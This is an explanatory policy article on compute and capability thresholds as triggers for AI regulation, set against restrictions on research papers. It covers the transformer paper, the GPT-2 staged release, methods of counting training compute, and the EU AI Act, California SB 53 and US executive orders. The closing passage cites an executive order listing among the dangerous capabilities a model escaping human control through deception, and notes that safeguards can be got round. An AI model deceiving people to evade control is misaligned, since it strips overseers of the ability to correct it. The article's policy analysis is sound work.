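# Compute and Capability Thresholds for AI Models as an Alternative to Restricting Research Papers

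## Why research papers proved hard to restrict

Governments and AI companies use compute and capability thresholds to decide which artificial intelligence models need extra safety measures. A compute threshold is a legal threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and laws set thresholds at values such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs. A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such as material help in making a biological weapon, that calls for extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Under both kinds of threshold, a company's duties depend on the models it has built.

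An older idea was to restrict the publication of research. In 2018 and 2019 several researchers asked whether some findings in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, should be published late, in part or not at all. Biotechnology and computer security already had such customs. But machine learning papers mostly describe general methods, which creates a scoping problem, meaning that it is hard to write a rule that covers the dangerous cases and leaves out the harmless ones. Every rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings something under it, such as a paper's content, a model's training compute or a test result. A trigger can catch a harmless case (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative).

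### Papers, methods, models and weights

People who talk about "publishing AI" often confuse four things. A paper is a document. A method is the procedure it describes, which anyone who understands it can use. A trained model is produced by running a method on data, which takes a lot of computer time. The model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A model has open weights if its developer puts them online for anyone to download.

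A research paper is usually free, but turning its method into a strong model takes skill, data, chips and money. Once the model is trained, copying its weights takes almost no effort or money. A rule on papers therefore applies when people have spent the least on a method and know the least about what will follow from it.

### The transformer as a worked case

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks that most large language models now use. Their subject was translation. Earlier systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, each step waiting for the one before. The transformer handles all positions at once. For each word it computes a "query", compares that query with a "key" for every word in the sentence, and turns the matches into proportions that add up to one. It then uses those proportions to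 take a weighted average of a third set of numbers, the "values". In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, dₖ is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. The formula applies to any sequence that a programmer can write as numbers, and nothing in it is specific to language, let alone weapons or fraud.

"Attention Is All You Need" reported results that looked harmless, and it does not mention misuse. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger model scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, and beat the previous best by more than two points. The design also did well on parsing, the grammatical analysis of sentences. The larger model had 213 million parameters (another word for weights) and took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips. Vaswani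 and colleagues estimated that training took 2.3 × 10^19 operations. A threshold of 10^26 operations is roughly four million times higher. They released their code and planned to extend the design to images, audio and video.

Suppose a rule in 2017 had required review of papers describing dangerous AI capabilities. A conscientious reviewer would have passed the transformer paper, and rightly, given the evidence in its text. Yet by February 2019 OpenAI had built a transformer that it considered too risky to release in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists foreseeable uses for such systems, including writing assistants, dialogue agents and better translation. It also lists abuses that rely on the same method, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing.

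A rule wide enough to catch the transformer paper, which a narrow rule would have missed, might have covered any paper that makes sequence models markedly better or cheaper to train. But Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with rival systems, such as ByteNet and ConvS2S, that came out of research with the same aim. The wider rule would therefore have restricted much of the field for the sake of one paper whose importance nobody could yet see.

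Some papers can be scoped because a harmful use is part of their purpose, which gives a reviewer a basis for judging them. Foundational work is harder to scope.

### The debate over publication, 2018–2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early call for caution by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, suggested "pre-publication risk assessment" for areas of special concern, such as digital security. This meant analysing what risks a capability would bring if it became widely available, then deciding whether to publish it and how much. The report framed the proposal as a question for research and said such measures might be premature until people knew better which technical work was most relevant to security.

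Brundage and colleagues gave the example of voice synthesis that imitates a chosen speaker, which criminals could use for fraud. They noted that openness has some value even there, for people who test defences. The example suits the proposal because the research aims to produce the very capability that could be abused. An assessor of the transformer paper would first have had to guess what capability would result. Brundage and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone can tell in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities are likely to be abused.

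They also pointed out that openness comes in degrees. A group can share a rough idea, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), or a trained model with source code and tutorials. The less it shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to get the same result, whether for legitimate or malicious use. They thought controls on the spread of code alone were unlikely to succeed fully, since some people would not comply and well-resourced actors could turn to espionage.

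OpenAI ran the best-known experiment a year later. Its model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI therefore restricted the model rather than the paper in the case that people most often remember as an AI lab refusing to publish. It said it did not go further because the underlying techniques were so central to AI that controlling research on them would slow the entire field.

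In May the company adopted what it called staged release, in which larger and larger versions come out over time so that others can study each before the next. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives the full sequence:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

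Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response among academic language researchers as largely negative. Many of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. But OpenAI reported that, by August, a team at the software company Hugging Face and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. It concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible".

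OpenAI said in the same update that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also replicated it that August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI had expected something like this. Its stated aim was to limit who could reproduce the model at first and to give people time to discuss it, and by that standard the nine months between the first and last releases count as a modest success.

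It is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse", but Hagendorff doubted that its monitoring, which focused on online communities, could have detected private plans or later abuse. A lack of visible misuse could mean that the policy worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

Hagendorff also made the most systematic attempt at review criteria. "Forbidden knowledge" here means knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. The proposal is for reviewers to rate a piece of work from low to high on five points:

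- how large the harm could be, from a few individuals to whole societies
- how soon it could come
- how easily people can get at the knowledge
- how much skill they need to obtain it
- how aware others are that the knowledge has emerged or that someone is abusing it

The scheme is sensible for the cases that prompted it. One was a study by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang on inferring sexual orientation from photographs of faces, a topic that plainly poses a threat to gay people. Another was Pluribus, a poker program that beat professionals. Its makers published only pseudocode, to protect the poker community and online poker companies. A reviewer can fill in all five ratings for work like that. For the transformer in 2017, the first two ratings would have been guesses. The other ratings depend on those two, because how easily people can obtain knowledge hardly matters if nobody can say what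 harm it would do.

Hagendorff also argues that efforts to restrict foundational research are misguided because machine learning is mostly general-purpose. On this view, the only reasonable targets are very specific strands of applied work, such as synthetic media. Restricting even this work would reduce scientific freedom.

Journals also could not screen all research, because companies do research without going through them and preprint servers let researchers post papers without thorough review. Hagendorff cites a survey in which most researchers opposed letting editors reject papers over the social acceptability of their findings. When mathematicians were asked about a hypothetical algorithm that would break encryption, they typically said they would post it online at once.

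### The turn to models

By 2023 the discussion had shifted from research papers to models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One was Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use.

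Anderljung and colleagues argued that oversight has to begin during development because of three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release, and testers may not notice them. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Models also spread, through open release, theft or imitation, to people whom regulators cannot reach. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties that would show regulators what developers are building, and powers to enforce compliance, possibly including licences.

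To do that, a regulator must know which models are in scope before they exist, which raises the scoping problem again. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate models that might have dangerous capabilities, but they conceded that no rigorous method could establish in advance whether a planned model would have them. One simple option was to use training compute as a stand-in, with 10^26 operations as an example threshold. They thought that the computing alone would cost about $100 million or more at the prices of the time.

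Compute thresholds are appealing compared with restrictions on papers. Developers plan their computing budgets carefully, so they know before a training run starts roughly how much compute it will use. The measure is objective, and it correlates with both how capable a model is and how well its developer can afford to comply. A small university group can be sure it falls far below the threshold, which Anderljung and colleagues considered important enough to recommend a clear exemption.

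They acknowledged that thresholds had limits. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, would let more dangerous models fall below a fixed compute threshold over time. Any definition would probably cover too much, and none of the options seemed fully satisfying to them. The scheme also depended on highly capable models continuing to need large resources. If millions of people could build one, they wrote, the best approach might change, perhaps towards controlling uses and defending against harm.

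Thresholds do a job that publication rules might have done, keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading unchecked, without restricting papers. They were not declared to be a substitute for such rules, and lawmakers do not appear to have drafted a general limit on machine learning papers, found it unworkable and chosen thresholds instead. Anderljung and colleagues compared their proposal with regulation by sector, not with limits on papers. They thought sector rules, such as those for AI in policing or critical infrastructure, were valuable but likely to leave some of the most severe risks uncovered. The latest US federal framework for AI also applies to models, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, observed that its text was unpublished and its coverage unclear.

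Governments are still interested in restricting research. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, was considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research by AI companies, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The options included security clearances for sensitive work and limits on how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026) wrote in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the agency might also get a first look at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work.

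These options are under discussion and cover a single subject that is unusually easy to identify. The significance of a result that breaks a cipher is obvious in a way that the transformer's never was. Even so, harmless cases are hard to separate from harmful ones. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, objected that the people who find flaws are often the people who get them fixed, so limiting the research could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed.

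### Five tests for a trigger

Papers, compute and test results all have to do the same job if they are to serve as triggers, so it helps to hold them to the same questions:

1. Can someone decide in advance whether the rule applies?
2. Does the trigger catch few harmless cases?
3. Does it miss few dangerous ones?
4. Does it stay valid over time?
5. Is there an identifiable party to bind?

This is a working yardstick, not an established legal standard. It overlaps with a list of criteria that Anderljung and colleagues cite for legal definitions, which should be precise, understandable, practicable, flexible, and neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. The fifth question is added because a clear definition can still be useless if the people it describes are anonymous, too many to supervise or out of reach.

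A rule on papers falls short on the first test. An editor can read a manuscript before publication but may not be able to tell what others will build with it. The second and third tests conflict for any trigger, because widening a rule to miss fewer of its targets also makes it catch more of everything else. The conflict is especially severe for papers on general methods, since the important ones look so much like the rest. It persists for narrow topics such as voice imitation or code-breaking, though it is less severe.

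An even greater difficulty is that a published method cannot be recalled, and its risk depends on how much data and computing power people later apply to it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Two years later, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a transformer-based language model, because it was concerned about misuse. Rereading the 2017 paper would not have explained the difference. Compute thresholds also become outdated, but a legislature can change them for future models.

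Papers do better on the fifth test than one might expect, because they have named authors, usually with an employer. But those authors do not control how others use their work. Binding the eight people who wrote the transformer paper would not have restrained the groups that later used it to train large models. The party paying for a $100 million training run is also easy to identify, and it decides whether the run goes ahead, which tests the model gets and who may use it.

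## How training compute is counted

A law that applies at 10^25 or 10^26 operations needs an agreed method for counting them. Developers estimate the total instead of counting each operation, using either the size of the model and the amount of training data or the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates should roughly agree. It is harder to decide which of a company's computations count toward a particular model, and harder still for an outsider to check the result.

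### Counting from parameters and data

For most language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Text that the developer runs through the model twice counts twice.

The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs with each parameter for each token. On the way forward through the network, it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards, calculating two results for each parameter. One is how the error would change if the parameter changed, which it uses to adjust the parameter. The other is how the error would change if the incoming number changed,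 which it uses to carry the correction to the previous layer. Each result takes another multiplication and addition, so working backwards adds four operations, making six in all.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model from July 2024, makes a good worked case. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

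That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula, but the Commission recommends it only for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

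Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and each token passes through 32 billion parameters. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations using the full trillion, far above the EU threshold, and 2.9 × 10^24 using 32 billion, well below it. The lower figure is correct because the law counts operations, and the parameters a token doesn't pass through add none.

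The formula also leaves out the computation a transformer uses to compare tokens with one another (the query-and-key step), which grows with the length of the text. The ratio of this omitted computation to the computation the formula counts is roughly the number of tokens in view divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with a width of 16,000 that reads 8,000 tokens at once, the omission is about 4%. With a million tokens in view, the omitted part would be about five times as large as the counted part. The Commission adds a condition meant to exclude such cases, but it compares the length of the text with the number of parameters instead of the width, so practically any language model would meet it.

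### Counting from chips and hours

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design. The developer multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. In one European Commission example, training an unnamed language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

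The estimate for the original transformer fits the same pattern and works out at about 9.5 trillion operations a second for each chip.

Utilisation is the least reliable input when estimating compute from hardware and training time. A run of Llama's size would take 16,000 H100s eight weeks at 50% utilisation and ten weeks at 40%. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but assumed 50% when the true figure was 40% would overestimate the total compute by a quarter.

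The Commission tolerates errors of about that size. A company may use any method if its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and it must write down its assumptions. The margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, because anything from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 lies between the two thresholds. It matters near a threshold, where a developer who estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may actually be just over 10^25.

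Every operation counts the same, regardless of its numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to them finishes training sooner, but its operation count stays the same. California's law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so it would also cover training with whole numbers if developers one day adopt it.

### What belongs in the total

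Developers build a model in stages. The first, pre-training, teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also have models write synthetic data, which they can use in any of these stages.

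The 6ND estimate fits pre-training best. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates attempts, and generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the developer then trains on an attempt, each of its tokens takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate and six to learn from. If the developer discards the attempt, each token takes about two. A company that knows only how many tokens it trained on will leave the discarded attempts out of its compute count.

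For ordinary models, the European Commission counts only the computing that directly updates the model's parameters, but for the 10^25 threshold it uses a cumulative count that generally includes all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of earlier ones, it must also count the compute used to train them.

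California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information, has a much shorter definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), total training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

| Computing | EU count for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
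|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, with rejects | Included | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate reward model | Left out | Not mentioned |
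| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Left out | Not mentioned |

The last row, distillation, matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If a teacher as big as Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens for a student with eight billion parameters, generating them takes about 8 × 10^23 operations and training the student on them takes about 5 × 10^22. The Commission would count both, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher, although the student's abilities derive from that training. The student's total would therefore be less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

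For this reason, Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks California may have to add the teacher's compute to the student's, but admits that this would blur the distinction between models. The Commission's choice is easier to apply, because a company that distils someone else's model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend counting only pre-training compute, a narrower measure than either government's. They argue that the statistical evidence that more compute makes better models concerns pre-training, and that nobody has shown a similar relationship for the sum of all stages. Recounting after every round of fine-tuning would also be a great burden, since many companies may adapt the same model.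 Fine-tuning also used little compute in the cases they knew, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

That last argument is weaker now, because developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning. Even in 2024, the later stages' small share of compute was a doubtful reason to exclude them, since Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They proposed applying those improvements when testing the model but leaving them out of the compute count.

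### The lower EU threshold

The EU also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. The AI Act defines them by their generality and the range of tasks they can do, which is hard for a small company to check. The European Commission therefore added an indicator, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate either language, or images or video from text.

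The preamble to the EU AI Act says that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Estimates of the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations. By the 6ND formula, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter model.

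The Commission acknowledges that the indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The threshold sorts most models easily, but deciding whether the rest are in scope still requires someone to examine what they can do.

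### When another company modifies the model

Thousands of companies adapt models they did not build. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or another 5.2 trillion tokens of training. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently come close to this threshold. A company that exceeds it has duties mainly for the modification itself, unless the original was a model with systemic risk, in which case the modified model is also classified as one.

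The Commission chose a fraction because the same extra data takes more compute to process on a bigger model. A fixed number would have included minor changes to large models and excluded major changes to small ones.

A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. Anyone can calculate Llama's training compute because Meta published the number of training tokens. If Meta had kept that number secret, a modifier could have become responsible after using about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise take.

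SB 53 has no such minimum fraction for fine-tuning. If one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 more, the second company has used about 2% of the original compute and takes on no obligations under the EU rule. Under SB 53, the two amounts are added together, and the total of 1.01 × 10^26 is just over the threshold.

Curl reads the statute as adding the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to fine-tune it. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weights models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a Qwen model were large enough, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. But if the original training compute didn't count, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could offer their own near-frontier models with little oversight. Curl suggests counting both but applying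 the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

Airbnb has a better defence under the statute than Curl allows. In AGORA's copy, the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. On a natural reading, this covers only the company's own computing, so Airbnb could hold a frontier model without being a frontier developer. A court or the legislature would have to settle the question.

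### Revisions in 2026

Neither threshold appears to have changed by early December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the compute thresholds and still gives 10^23 as the indicator. The Commission included a review among its priorities for the year in an internal note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

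Under California's law, the California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend, so changing the compute threshold in the definition would take further action by the state.

### The case for counting compute

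Heim and Koessler defend compute by comparing it with the alternatives. A regulator that wants to act before a model exists needs something it can measure at that point, and test results and user numbers are only available later.

The argument that a model's danger rises with its training compute has three steps. Models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning they make smaller errors in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because people can misuse them in more ways and because more people come to depend on them.

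Compute also has practical advantages. Developers know the approximate total in advance, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, and the European Commission relies on this when it tells them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. After training, developers can compare the planned total with their records. Compute is also fairly hard to game, according to Heim and Koessler. A developer might train a model to score badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Distillation is an exception, at least where the teacher model's training compute is not counted.

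The cost of large training runs also keeps small developers below a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25. They call their assumed rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 optimistic. They must also have assumed optimistic utilisation, since at 50% the larger run would cost about $100 million, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had given. As chips improve, a fixed threshold gradually reaches developers with less money. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years.

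They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and acknowledge that none of the three links is tight. Some abilities improve in jumps while loss falls smoothly, and larger models have done worse on some tasks. Danger also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks.

From this they conclude that a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, and that more accurate measures should decide the expensive ones. Compute should therefore be a first filter. A company whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can start at the threshold, provided that the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU already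 regulates large online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates for society, although the number of users doesn't measure those risks.

It is sensible to use a rough number like compute as a first filter. This answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, because a harmless model above the threshold gets a second look and can be exempted after some paperwork and testing. The filter does less about dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage unless the regulator has another way to bring them in. The people who design and run the tests must still make the difficult judgement of whether a given model is dangerous.

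### Who can check a private count

Anyone can estimate the training compute of an open-weights model from its parameter count and the number of training tokens, if the developer publishes the token count. For closed models, both numbers are usually secret. Even for open models, outsiders rarely know how much reinforcement learning or private synthetic data the developer used. Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed the compute used to train Qwen, so regulators and the companies that build on it have to guess.

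The research group Epoch AI tracks from the outside which models exceed 10^23 and 10^25 operations. When the Commission published its guidelines in 2025, the group had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack. It was therefore unsure about more than a third of the candidates.

Outside estimates of the largest models' training compute have also been wrong. In early 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26-class model. He issued a correction after Anthropic told him that it was not, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates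 had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as a count under California's rules would have to (backslashN, 2026). These corrections are probably right, but they all come from Anthropic, which has an interest in where the count falls.

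Cloud companies could provide a more independent check. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. From the number of chips, their peak speed and the hours used, it can calculate an upper limit on the true count, even without knowing the utilisation. But it may not be able to tell a training run from a service answering customers' questions, and it sees only part of a run that a developer spreads over several suppliers. This check is also unavailable when a developer uses its own data centres.

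Regulators start from what developers tell them. In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must give the European Commission its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026, but so far its AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Under SB 53, the report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but need not give its training compute. A developer that believes it is below the threshold does not publish this report. The law does direct the California Department of Technology to favour definitions that people other than the developer can verify, so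 the department's recommendations may address verification.

The most thorough check would be an audit of the company's own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, with the chip-hours used and the model it served. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the log would also show how much compute went into each model. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary step in this direction. The company has begun publishing how it divides its computing between activities, and plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data to monitor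 such figures.

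## What the EU and US rules use as their trigger

The EU and the US federal government both wanted to cover models with unusually strong or dangerous abilities. Because nobody can reliably predict which models will have them, both governments defined these models by capability but used training compute to decide which developers had to report. California kept the compute threshold but left capability out of its definition. The federal order of June 2026 instead relies on test results and has no compute threshold.

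### The EU AI Act

Every developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties under the AI Act, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The online summary *General-Purpose AI Model Governance* lists additional duties for developers of models "with systemic risk": testing the model, including with deliberate attacks; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and maintaining adequate cybersecurity.

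According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters this stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific advisers.

*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative and doesn't list dangerous tasks, so a model can meet it whether or not anyone has found something harmful that it can do.

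The EU AI Act uses training compute only as evidence of high-impact capabilities, which it presumes a model has if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls the threshold an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, similarly describes the threshold as a first attempt to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing.

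The presumption matters because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The procedure is in the European Commission's text of *Article 52*:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. With the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
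3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the stricter group.
4. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, subject to trade secrets.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can avoid the systemic-risk classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The developer may have to prove this absence of risk before it has finished training the model.

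A relative definition and a fixed number will also diverge as models improve. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was close to the best models available when Meta released it in July 2024, but it is now far behind them. A model released today with the same abilities and training compute would still meet the presumption but not the definition in the recital. Its developer could argue this to the Commission, though the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few such arguments to succeed.

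The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 adds the number of business and private users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. A model with mediocre abilities could therefore qualify if many businesses use it.

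Designation is slower than a presumption because somebody has to notice the model and make a case against it. It can also be reversed, since a developer with detailed new reasons may ask for reassessment six months after the decision. Article 52 gives this right only to developers whose models the Commission has designated. A developer whose model met the compute threshold makes its case when it notifies the Commission.

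The Commission can change the number without a new law. Article 51 directs it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect within half a year of adoption. Because the wording is mandatory ("shall adopt"), the Commission would find it harder to defend leaving an outdated number in place, though it still decides when a change is necessary.

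The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, none of which changes Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. The most closely related amendment concerns codes of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate. The Omnibus also restates the Commission's power to change the compute threshold. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

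### Federal orders in the United States

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, eight months before the EU adopted its Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined danger more directly than the EU's Act did. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally without human labels, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would.

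The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against many targets, and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, which is sensible because users can sometimes get round them and someone who steals the weights can remove them.

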